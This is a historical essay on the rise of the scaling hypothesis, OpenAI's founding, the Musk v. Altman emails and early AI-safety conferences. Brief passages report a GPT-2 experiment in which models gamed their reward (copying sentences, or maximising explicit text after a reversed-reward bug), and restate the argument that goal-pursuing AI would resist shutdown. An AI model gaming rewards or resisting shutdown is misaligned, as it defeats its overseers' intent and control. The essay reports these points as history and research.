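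Yudkowsky and Cannell drew opposite conclusions from DeepMind's work. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson had argued that future AI would get most of its ability from what it knew and from computing power, with new designs adding little. Cannell wrote in 2015 that recent evidence favoured Hanson. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that AlphaGo supported his own side, because one company with one big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else. Both cited DeepMind's Atari player, which Cannell saw as a general learner whose abilities came from its data, while Yudkowsky saw it as a clever design that had made dozens of specialists unnecessary.

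Both descriptions fit the Atari player, so it could not settle the argument. GPT-3 is better evidence for Cannell's view, because OpenAI built it mostly by enlarging a known design. Yudkowsky said that better hardware would make each new insight more powerful, but he still expected insights to cause the big jumps.

### Gwern's case for scaling

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern put forward a strong version of the bet on scaling. He proposed that once researchers have a network design that works on many kinds of problem, they can simply train ever larger copies on ever more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of it. Gwern cited Cannell's essay to support the idea that the brain works this way.

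The argument is easiest to follow for text. Suppose a network has to predict the next character, and we measure its error in bits, where a fifty-fifty guess has an error of one bit.

- A network that knows nothing needs 8 bits per character.
- Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5.
- Learning words and which of them occur together brings it below 3, and at about 2 the sentences start to make sense.
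- People manage about 0.7.

A network can make most of its early progress in predicting text without understanding it, but the last improvements require a lot of understanding. Gwern gives the example of a 73-character sentence in which Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A network that guesses between "he" and "she" loses one bit, or only about 0.014 bits per character, yet no human reader would get the pronoun wrong. To remove the remaining errors, the network would have to know that ice cream does not melt in a freezer, remember which characters are dead, and follow what each schemer at a dinner party believes about the others.

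Gwern had never found this argument convincing by itself. It shows that a perfect predictor of text would have to understand a great deal, but not that anyone could train one. Training might need more text than exists, or the network might use all its capacity to memorize facts. Gwern's answer to the second worry is that, with enough examples, memorizing takes more room than learning the general rule. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need to learn addition, but it can't store every sum on the internet.

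GPT-3 convinced Gwern that this happens in practice. It followed Kaplan's scaling law, and it could learn a new task from a few examples, although OpenAI had not designed it to.

GPT-3 surprised Gwern too. Gwern had expected a model of about 100 billion weights, but GPT-3 had 175 billion. Gwern had also taken the performance of other large models as a sign that returns were starting to diminish, and GPT-3 showed no such sign. Gwern had been very sceptical of the scaling idea between 2004 and 2010 and had found it more plausible every year since, rather than firmly believing it and keeping quiet until 2020.

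Gwern writes in the essay that in 2010 everyone who really believed in deep learning would have fitted into a moderate-sized conference room, and names Moravec, Schmidhuber, Sutskever, Legg and Amodei among the few who could have foreseen the next decade. This is an impression, not a count. The list is generous if it means people who had bet on scaling, since Moravec and Legg had made weaker bets and Amodei dates his own hypothesis to 2017. A stricter list would be shorter, which supports Gwern's main point.

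Gwern also thought that OpenAI had bet on the strong version of the scaling hypothesis, while DeepMind expected to find the brain's algorithms one at a time and scale each one up. As evidence, Gwern noted in October 2020 that nobody else had published a model anywhere near the size of GPT-3. But publications are a poor guide to what a laboratory's researchers currently believe. DeepMind trained Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3, in November and December 2020 and published it a year later.

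### Five reasons for silence

Few people on LessWrong argued for scaling before GPT-3, but some may have believed in it and said nothing. The silence could have at least five explanations, and each should have left different evidence.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Disbelief | Objections, forecasts and lost bets from the time |
| Lack of interest | People who knew of the results, did not dispute them and wrote about other things |
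| Fear of speeding up AI | Private notes or messages that endorse scaling and give this reason for not publishing |
| An employer's secrecy | Internal documents, or people who spoke up once they had left |
| Fear of ridicule | Believers who spoke only to friends, or who complained of mockery at the time |

The evidence for disbelief is by far the best. Cannell's critics wrote down their objections in 2015. Yudkowsky later said he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress, which is good evidence that his doubts were sincere.

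Some people knew about the growth in computing power and still did not expect much from it. One commenter remembers an argument that circulated from about 2018 to 2021. It started from OpenAI's 2018 report that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, the argument went, computing power would grow about 27 million times in seven years, which nobody could pay for, so the boom would end by 2025 unless AGI came first. The true doubling time was probably six to ten months. At eight months, computing power would grow about 1,400 times in seven years, which companies could afford.

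Lack of interest is harder to distinguish from disbelief, because people rarely follow research they expect to fail. LessWrong readers did argue at length about Cannell's essay and AlphaGo. But according to Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), the GPT-3 paper appeared "to no fanfare and much scoffing", and the usual reaction was disappointment.

Professional researchers would have had reason to fear ridicule, since some of their peers had thought Legg crazy. That fear explains the silence on LessWrong less well, because Cannell's essay was popular there and he argued for it without apparent embarrassment.

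Employers did keep some things private. Amodei's 2017 memo is the most likely example. He described it publicly only in 2026, but nothing suggests that OpenAI told him to keep the idea to himself. OpenAI published its figures on computing power in 2018 and the scaling law in January 2020. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, but it did not hide the idea that larger models work better.

### Did fear keep anyone quiet?

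By 2018, at least one organization, MIRI, had an explicit policy of keeping new research results private unless it chose to release them. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), published that November, explained why it had recently decided "to default to nondisclosure on new results", as its *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) put it. The research was on what MIRI called "deconfusion", meaning work to make it possible to think clearly about AI alignment at all. MIRI was open about the policy itself, and a LessWrong post, *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018), linked to the announcement the same day.

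The policy shows that MIRI took the danger of publishing seriously, but not that anyone there believed in scaling. It covered MIRI's own results, not its staff's opinions about other people's networks. MIRI had also said openly in 2017 that it was taking existing methods more seriously. Still, such a policy would hide documents that could show belief in scaling, so the lack of evidence from MIRI means less than it would from a more open organization.

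Yudkowsky came closer to first-hand, dated testimony in his AlphaGo post of March 2016. He imagined a later, more general algorithm making a sudden leap, and said he was leaving out specifics for the same reason he didn't discuss his ideas "for building really great bioweapons". So he was holding back ideas because he thought them dangerous. But these were ideas about algorithms, and a few lines later he again attributed big jumps to insight.

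The rest of the evidence comes from memories recorded after GPT-3. *Just Pivot to AI*, a LessWrong post written after ChatGPT came out, says that it had been "extremely risky" and "very unethical" to do anything that might convince more people of the scaling hypothesis while it was still a secret. This is good evidence that some people came to hold a norm against promoting the hypothesis. The author does not mention having kept quiet before GPT-3. "Secret" here seems to mean a truth that few people accepted, since the post says that the "proof" was already public.

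A commenter in a later discussion went further and claimed to have predicted the main trends in deep learning while "intentionally keeping off the record". The commenter also remembered telling people at MIRI in about 2016 or 2017 that big enough networks could learn almost any program, and named some who might confirm it. This is the closest thing to testimony from someone who believed in scaling but kept quiet about it. But the commenter gave no clear reason for the silence, and admitted to restating the old claim with hindsight.

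There are good reasons to discount such memories. Gwern noticed that within six months of GPT-3, researchers were rushing to say they had predicted it all along. Memories of AlphaGo also conflict. The same commenter recalled that everyone around MIRI seemed surprised it came so early, while someone who had been in MIRI's office that week remembered people treating it as the kind of thing they had always warned about. The commenter, when asked, could not remember where the impression of surprise came from.

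All of these recollections together are weaker evidence than a single email from before May 2020 in which someone endorsed scaling and explained why they would not do so in public. Without such an email, there is no good evidence that fear of speeding up AI kept many believers in scaling quiet.

Gwern, who did worry about AI, publicly made the case for scaling in 2020. At the time Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organizations' approach to research, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". In 2022 Gwern still expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models. ChatGPT came out that November, and those companies soon gave the public that access.

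## Risk-concerned builders at OpenAI, 2015 to 2020

Several founders of OpenAI, which built GPT-3, feared where such research might lead. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop people from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

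In June the two men agreed to start a laboratory that would try to build the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". They announced OpenAI in December as a non-profit, with Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the announcement that human-level AI could benefit society enormously, and could damage it just as much if people built or used it incorrectly, though they did not mention extinction. They wanted a leading institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

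### The emails and the trial

Much of the evidence about the founders' private reasons comes from Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the non-profit mission. Many emails became public in 2024, and more followed when the case went to trial in April 2026.

The founders feared both that AGI would escape human control and that Google, and Demis Hassabis in particular, would control it. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Even a complete solution to alignment would not remove the second fear, which is about what a person could do with an obedient machine. That fear counts as AI-risk concern only if a permanent dictatorship would be comparable to extinction.

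The trial exhibits also contain good evidence of the first fear. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman proposed in October 2015 that he and Musk start a Safety Board to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. The next month Musk wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". These private messages are better evidence than anything the two men said in court ten years later. But Altman was asking Musk for money and knew what Musk was afraid of, so his emails are weaker evidence of his own beliefs. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

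Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) also identifies Hassabis as an early critic whose name earlier releases had hidden. On 2 January 2016, he wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the risk to the world, and he linked to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Should AI Be Open?"

Musk forwarded this to Sutskever, who took seriously the argument that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI. He thought everyone should share the benefits, but that OpenAI need not share the science. In the meantime, openness was useful for recruiting. Musk replied, "Yup." Within a month of the launch, OpenAI's research director had privately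 accepted much of the case against openness, its most popular promise. OpenAI has since quoted Sutskever's email to argue that its mission never required it to open-source AGI.

In 2017 the founders discussed creating a for-profit company to pay for more computing power, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Brockman and Sutskever objected that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and should not adopt a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalls that the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk said maybe he should pass it to his children. Musk left the board in February 2018.

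The trial did not settle who had been faithful to the mission, because the jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May for being filed too late and did not rule on their merits (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," and remarked that Musk, despite the risks he described, was building a company in the same business (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026).

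### Sutskever on scale and on danger

Sutskever had helped build the network that won the 2012 image contest, and he believed in large networks early. In a conference talk in December 2014, he said that with a large data set and a very big neural network, "success is guaranteed". He meant tasks such as translation, where each training example has a right answer. Amodei met him shortly before OpenAI opened. In 2023 Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that one of the first things Sutskever said to him was, "The models, they just want to learn."

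Sutskever was more cautious in his emails to Musk. In February 2016 he wrote that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked "key ideas", and that massive computer clusters help but "play a less important role". By July 2017 he gave hardware much more weight, writing in an email OpenAI later published that neural networks had been the right approach all along and had needed modern hardware to work. He wanted to increase OpenAI's 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible.

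But he listed several missing ideas, such as how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another. He expected researchers to find them once they had enough computing power to finish the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. This was a bet on deep learning, with computing power as a way to discover new methods, but not quite a bet on scaling. He also predicted that within three years AI would completely solve robotics, prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming contests. None of the three had happened by July 2020, though AI has since done the last two.

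The clearest private endorsement of scaling in the released emails came from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla. In January 2018 he told Musk that he strongly suspected computing power was necessary "and possibly even sufficient" for AGI, because the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He gave no sign that he was keeping this opinion quiet for safety reasons. No comparable email has turned up from the people around LessWrong.

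Sutskever's email to Musk about Hassabis's message shows that he was thinking about unsafe AI by January 2016. In September 2017 he and Brockman criticized AI experts who did not really believe they would build AGI and so dismissed safety. In footage for the documentary *iHuman* (2019), he compared AGI's likely attitude to people with people's attitude to animals. We are fond of animals, he said, but we do not ask their permission before building a road. At the 2026 trial he testified that a now-disbanded safety team he had helped lead at OpenAI had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

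### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei formed a stronger view of scale through experiments. He told Patel that he had read Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's early work by about 2005, but that AI then seemed nowhere near what they described. The 2012 image network changed his mind. About a year after his argument with Yudkowsky at MIRI's meeting, he joined Andrew Ng's group at the Chinese company Baidu, where his task was to build the best speech-recognition system he could. He added layers, trained for longer and used more data, and saw very consistent patterns in the results.

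At first he assumed this was unique to speech. Then he saw the same thing in robotics and in OpenAI's work on the video game Dota. GPT-1, a language model by his colleague Alec Radford, finally convinced him, because it needed only a little extra training to take on other tasks.

He set out the idea in a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Its claim was that clever new techniques matter very little and that only a few things matter a lot. In February 2026 he listed seven of them for Patel from memory:

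1. the amount of raw computing power
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can "scale to the moon", such as predicting text or earning reward for reaching a goal
6. normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a workable range
7. conditioning, which also helps to keep training numerically stable

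He described the last two together as "things around normalization or conditioning". The list covers robots and game-playing systems as well as language models, so it is broader than the scaling law he published with Kaplan in 2020.

The memo's date is uncertain. Amodei puts it in 2017, but he also said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have meant that Radford already had results inside the company, or he may have the year wrong. The memo does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't check its date, the list or how confident he was. Dating his bet on scaling to 2017 or 2018 is safer than dating it to 2017 alone.

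His recollection of giving scaling about even odds in 2019 does not necessarily conflict with this. He mentioned those odds while explaining how sure he was that AI would become "a country of geniuses in a data center". He could have been confident that larger networks would keep improving but unsure whether they would improve that far.

By 2023 Amodei had also come to hold a view close to one Yudkowsky had argued to him ten years earlier, that observation corrects a machine's beliefs but not its values. He told Patel that predicting text is about "facts not values". That training doesn't determine what the model should care about, so he did not expect scale to produce good values. On this view, a person who bets on scaling has more reason to work on alignment, because models will become more capable without becoming aligned.

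### "AI and Compute", GPT-2 and GPT-3

Amodei and Danny Hernandez published "AI and Compute" in May 2018. They estimated the computing power used in well-known training runs since 2012 and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months for the largest runs. It had grown more than 300,000 times in a little over five years. At the pace of Moore's law, doubling every two years, the increase would have been about seven times. They thought the trend might well continue for a while, and that people should prepare for systems far beyond the existing ones.

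Later estimates of the doubling time were two or three times as long. The analysis also measured only the computing power used in training, not the resulting performance. It showed that some developers were betting on computing power, but readers didn't learn how regular the returns were until Kaplan's paper.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on about eight million web pages. GPT-1 had trained mostly on fiction. Amodei told Patel that models began to generalize only when they trained on text as wide-ranging as GPT-2's. He remembers giving a model the prices and floor areas of some houses and watching it continue the pattern, doing a rough linear regression though it had never seen that exact task.

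At first, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI feared misuse by people rather than the model itself, but it presented the delay partly as practice for more dangerous systems. It had already said in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and Sutskever had told Musk much the same in 2016.

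Safety researchers at OpenAI also used GPT-2. In September 2019 Daniel Ziegler, Christiano, Amodei and five colleagues trained it on people's comparisons of its writing, which extended the human-preferences experiment from robots and games to language. They reported two failures. When they trained it to summarize articles, it learned mainly to copy sentences, because the people judging the summaries relied on rules of thumb that favoured copying. In another run, a programming error reversed the reward. The judges had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write as much of it as possible. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

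GPT-3 followed in May 2020. OpenAI did not publish its weights, but sold access through an online service and licensed the model to Microsoft. Musk complained that this seemed like the opposite of open. Altman told him in October that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars", and that Microsoft was the best way to get the money with the least compromise, according to The Verge.

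Several people who built these models also did safety research. The table leaves out authors whose safety work came later.

| Author | Worked on | Safety research by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | "AI and Compute", GPT-2, GPT-3 | "Concrete Problems", human preferences, GPT-2 comparisons |
| Alec Radford | GPT-2, GPT-3 | GPT-2 comparisons |
| Jeffrey Wu | GPT-2, GPT-3 | GPT-2 comparisons |
| Tom Brown | GPT-3 | Human preferences, GPT-2 comparisons |
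| Daniel Ziegler | GPT-3 | GPT-2 comparisons |
| Jack Clark | GPT-3 | The boat-race example of a faulty reward |
| Amanda Askell | GPT-3 | A paper on why alignment research needs social scientists |

The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, so these seven were a minority. But Brown was listed first, which usually means the person who did the most work, and Amodei was listed last, which usually means the person who directed it.

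### Building AI to make it safer

OpenAI's case for building advanced AI began with Altman's 2015 premise that nobody could prevent it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI added that policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affected society, and that a laboratory also had to be at the cutting edge. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next 2 years". Brockman had put the reason more bluntly when he wrote "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" in an email to Musk that January.

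The best evidence for this strategy is the work on human comparisons. Researchers could not have tried the method on language without a model that wrote reasonably well, and the method later became a standard part of training chat models. People also tend to discover failures like the reversed reward by running a system. But Ziegler and his colleagues used the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly the month before they published. Their work shows that safety research benefits from capable models, though it gives less support to the claim that safety researchers have to build them.

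Critics reply that OpenAI started a race. A commenter on LessWrong's *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman* argues that DeepMind had no real competition until Musk, afraid of Google, helped launch OpenAI. Yudkowsky has written that the launch badly damaged humanity's chances of survival. Ortutay and O'Brien report that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and paid expert witness for Musk, told the court that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. In 2018, Karpathy wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing, it might be "making things worse" by giving its rival free research.

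The founders' emails support the critics. Before the launch, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to the budgets of Google and Facebook. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's staff and proposed raises of $100,000 to $200,000 each. A year later Musk wondered whether the non-profit structure had been a mistake, because people felt less urgency. The Verge reported that Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk and OpenAI, told him in February 2018 that slowing Hassabis down was the only clearly good action she could see.

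These messages show that OpenAI was racing, but they offer little evidence about whether DeepMind sped up in response. The clearest sign that Google sped up came later, after the success of ChatGPT. According to notes Gwern added to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that success led Google's chief executive to merge DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI laboratory, and direct it to build a competing language model. Work on Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose network, stopped as a result.

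OpenAI's defenders can answer that DeepMind was already trying to build AGI with Google's money. Karpathy put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs at about $250 million, not counting computing. Musk testified that Google had the money, computers and talent, and that "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Nando de Freitas, a former senior researcher at DeepMind, calls the emails' picture of the company "absolute rubbish". He told The Decoder that the people there "were simply scientists" (*Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"*, 2024). He has a fair answer to the talk of dictatorship, but the staff's good intentions would not have settled who controlled an AGI that Google owned.

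### DeepMind's different bet

The claim that somebody else would have done the work anyway is less convincing for large language models than for AGI research in general. DeepMind reportedly expected to need more fundamental advances, and Gwern thought it was looking for the brain's algorithms one at a time. DeepMind had access to the hardware. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 of them for AlphaGo. OpenAI had 600. Google's researchers had also just invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, but OpenAI enlarged it to 175 billion weights.

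OpenAI and DeepMind were closer in approach in 2017 than they were by 2020. Sutskever still expected to need new ideas, and Brockman's plan for the next three years, which he sent to Musk in January 2018, relied on agents that learn by competing with one another. DeepMind had used much the same approach for AlphaGo. The difference grew as OpenAI's language models kept improving.

Without OpenAI, DeepMind would still have been working towards AGI, but very large language models would probably have come later. Nobody can say how much later, because any well-funded group could have discovered the regularities that Kaplan and Amodei found. A delay would have helped safety only if researchers had used the time well, and many of the methods they now use were developed on language models. The critics have the better case that OpenAI sped up progress, but it is much harder to judge whether the extra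 speed did more harm than the research did good.

### The departures

OpenAI announced in late December 2020 that Amodei was leaving. He founded Anthropic the next year with a group that included his sister Daniela and five of his co-authors on the GPT-3 paper: Brown, Clark, Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Benjamin Mann. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* notes that some in Silicon Valley see him as a safety-minded leader who broke away, while others are much less flattering.

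Amodei said in 2023 that, after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, the group believed that models would keep getting better with more computing power, with almost no end in sight, and that they needed alignment work in addition to scaling. He has also said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

The departures are awkward for OpenAI's original argument, because some of the people who had done most to combine scaling with safety research decided they could do it better elsewhere. But the departures do not reassure critics of the race either. Altman and Musk had started OpenAI because they did not trust Google to build AGI, and Amodei's group responded to its disagreements with OpenAI by starting a third company to build advanced AI. Christiano, who left at about the same time, founded a research centre that did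 not train large models of its own.

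## Reception by machine-learning researchers and the 2015 and 2017 conferences

Most machine-learning researchers did not share the fears that had brought people to DeepMind and OpenAI. Before 2015, a researcher could lose colleagues' respect for thinking that AGI might arrive within a few decades, even without calling it a possible catastrophe. Legg has said that talk of AGI put people on the "lunatic fringe" in the early 2000s, and that DeepMind's founders still met a lot of eye-rolling at conferences in 2010. He told TIME that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who led a deep-learning group at the University of Montreal, were among those who had thought his forecast crazy, though both had bet on neural networks as heavily as anyone.

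Some of the evidence for a taboo is thin. A profile of Hassabis from *1843*, reposted by SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, describes him stalling on stage in San Francisco in August 2010 just before he said "AGI". But according to the profile he was trying to control his nerves, and his audience at the Singularity Summit had come to hear about AGI.

The penalty for speaking up seems to have been mostly social. Legg finished his doctorate, published in academic journals and sold a company to Google. But he kept going, and anyone who dropped the subject to protect a career would have left little record.

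### A worried student in Montreal

David Krueger saw the field's attitude from inside one of its main research groups. In 2009, as an undergraduate working in neuroscience, he heard a five-minute lecture on deep learning that ended with the usual conclusion that it did not work. In late 2012 he watched Hinton's online course and learned that it did. One network in the course wrote text one character at a time and made up plausible new words. Krueger had thought human-level AI was probably a century away, but now he thought it was more like a couple of decades away, which alarmed him. He went into AI largely out of fear of human extinction. As far as he knows, only Owain Evans, later a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, had done so earlier.

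Krueger started a master's degree in Montreal in 2013. He expected to find that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had never really thought about it. The last was mostly true. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger said that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

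Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the argument from maximizers famous. Krueger remembers nearly all AI researchers being annoyed by the press coverage, but he thinks it forced them to discuss the subject to defend themselves. Bengio, one of his supervisors, played down the danger on Canadian radio and shared the broadcast with his research group. Krueger objected by email, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

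Bengio said at the time that the worries came from reading too much science fiction. He also argued that whales have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. The whale comparison is a reasonable argument against the idea that size alone produces intelligence, but it does not address what would happen if a machine became more intelligent than people.

Krueger wrote his account in 2026, after years of campaigning, and people who remember being right when everyone else was wrong may exaggerate how alone they were. But he reproduces the email he sent at the time, so the evidence of his early concern does not depend on memory. He recalls that almost everyone he spoke to openly mocked him, but the hostility had limits. His supervisor argued with him at length, and he went on to a doctorate in the field.

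The best-known public dismissal came from Andrew Ng, who was running Baidu's AI research and had hired Amodei. In 2015 Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which might be a problem one day, though nobody had yet set foot there. The comparison works if people will have plenty of time to act once the danger is visible. Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that a better comparison was planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

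Russell had spoken publicly about the danger since 2013 and co-written the standard AI textbook, so critics could hardly call him an outsider. But Krueger recalls that the deep-learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as a representative of old-fashioned AI. The risk theorists therefore needed support from people who trained neural networks.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded in 2014 by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, invited AI researchers and risk theorists to San Juan for a long weekend. No journalists attended, and nobody could share another person's remarks without permission. According to a LessWrong post, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, the organizers kept the event private until it was over. These rules let sceptics and worriers speak without being quoted in the press, but they also left outsiders knowing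 who spoke and not much about what they said.

The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covers jobs and law as well as superintelligence. The planning committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Russell, and research directors from Google and Microsoft. On Sunday morning, Hassabis and others spoke about how and when people might create human-level AI, and the organizers postponed all questions about machines' goals until the afternoon. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk then spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with Legg and Yudkowsky on the panel.

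Christiano and Steinhardt also attended, as did Bill Hibbard, Yudkowsky's old opponent. Sutskever, then at Google, was the most prominent deep-learning researcher from outside DeepMind. Eleven months later he and Musk helped launch OpenAI, though the conference may not have given them the idea.

This meeting only partly brought machine-learning researchers together with people who feared AI. Legg and Hassabis had already known Yudkowsky for more than four years, and Steinhardt had argued with him at length in 2013. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, did not attend.

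All three did sign the open letter that followed. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Russell, Tegmark and the institute's Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft. The letter, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and adds, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, and over 8,000 people eventually did, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Legg, Christiano and Steinhardt.

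The letter came with a longer document of research priorities, which went further. It repeated the argument that a system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid being shut down, and cited MIRI's work on building systems that would accept correction, a problem MIRI had not solved. A researcher could sign the letter without agreeing with any of this or even reading the document. In his email to Bengio's group, Krueger complained that the document lacked urgency and guessed that this was deliberate, to win wider support.

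Signing the letter did not necessarily mean that a researcher was worried about AI. Bengio signed it, but he also sent his research group an article criticizing it, along with the broadcast in which he played down the danger. These positions are compatible because the letter called for AI that does what people want, and hardly anyone could object to that.

In a LessWrong discussion titled *Research Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, one reader was impressed that the institute had obtained signatures from the three leaders of deep learning. At a conference the year before, the reader had asked Bengio about the ethics of machine learning, and Bengio had asked whether he was talking to a reporter.

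Musk also promised $10 million for research grants after the conference. The Future of Humanity Institute was delighted that its kind of research was gaining "greater attention and acceptance in the AI community". Krueger noticed a limited change over the next year or so. Bengio moved fairly quickly from calling the worry nonsense to calling it valid but not pressing. Strangers at conferences stopped mocking Krueger. When he told them he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a cult member, politely changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

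### What the rest of the field thought in 2016

For "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", Katja Grace and four colleagues wrote in 2016 to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that within 45 years machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The survey also asked how good or bad such machines would be for humanity in the long run. Each respondent divided 100% among five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 5%. Respondents may have given every outcome a few per cent simply because it was listed. Even so, half of the researchers who answered gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome comparable to extinction, at a time when Krueger could hardly get a colleague to discuss it.

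Some respondents also read Russell's version of the argument from bad objectives. Russell adds that a machine will often push things that its score doesn't measure to extreme values, because it will accept any change in them for even a tiny gain in score.

| Question about Russell's argument | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is it an important problem? | 39% very important or among the most important in the field, 31% moderately, 30% not important or not real |
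| How valuable is it to work on it today, compared with other AI problems? | 63% less valuable, 28% equally valuable, 8% more valuable |

This was close to Bengio's new position. Most researchers thought the problem was real but didn't think anyone should drop other work for it.

The survey's main weakness as a test of the conferences is that nobody had put the same questions to the same kind of researcher before 2015. The answers therefore can't show that opinion had moved, only that it was less dismissive than Krueger's conversations suggested. The sample may also be skewed, since nearly four in five of the people invited did not answer, and those interested in AI's future may have been more likely to respond. Grace and her co-author Evans had also both attended the Puerto Rico conference, although that does not make their figures wrong.

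When the survey was repeated in 2022, six years later, the share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority had risen from about half to 69%. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5%.

### Asilomar, January 2017

The Future of Life Institute held its second conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed in 1975 to restrict experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. More of the leading deep-learning researchers came this time. Bengio and LeCun attended, as did Hassabis, Legg, Altman, Amodei, Bostrom and Musk.

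The blogger Scott Alexander, who also attended, described the conference in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) as partly a coming-out party for AI safety research. One of the most popular talks was about breaking the taboo on discussing AI safety. The speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his work on it from his professor, then learned that the professor was secretly working on it too.

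A conference can change a field's behaviour without changing anybody's mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 of 100 researchers think the problem deserves study, but each will say so only after hearing five others say it. Nobody will speak first. If the organizers invite five of them to say it on stage, the other 25 will then say it too, and the opinion will seem common rather than eccentric.

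Alexander thought the organizers had managed something like this. They scheduled an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of several days on weapons, bias and unemployment, so that sceptics could tell their friends they had come for the other topics. The sceptics then watched prestigious people win applause for praising safety research and heard others discuss their grants. He wrote that this spread the impression of agreement in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

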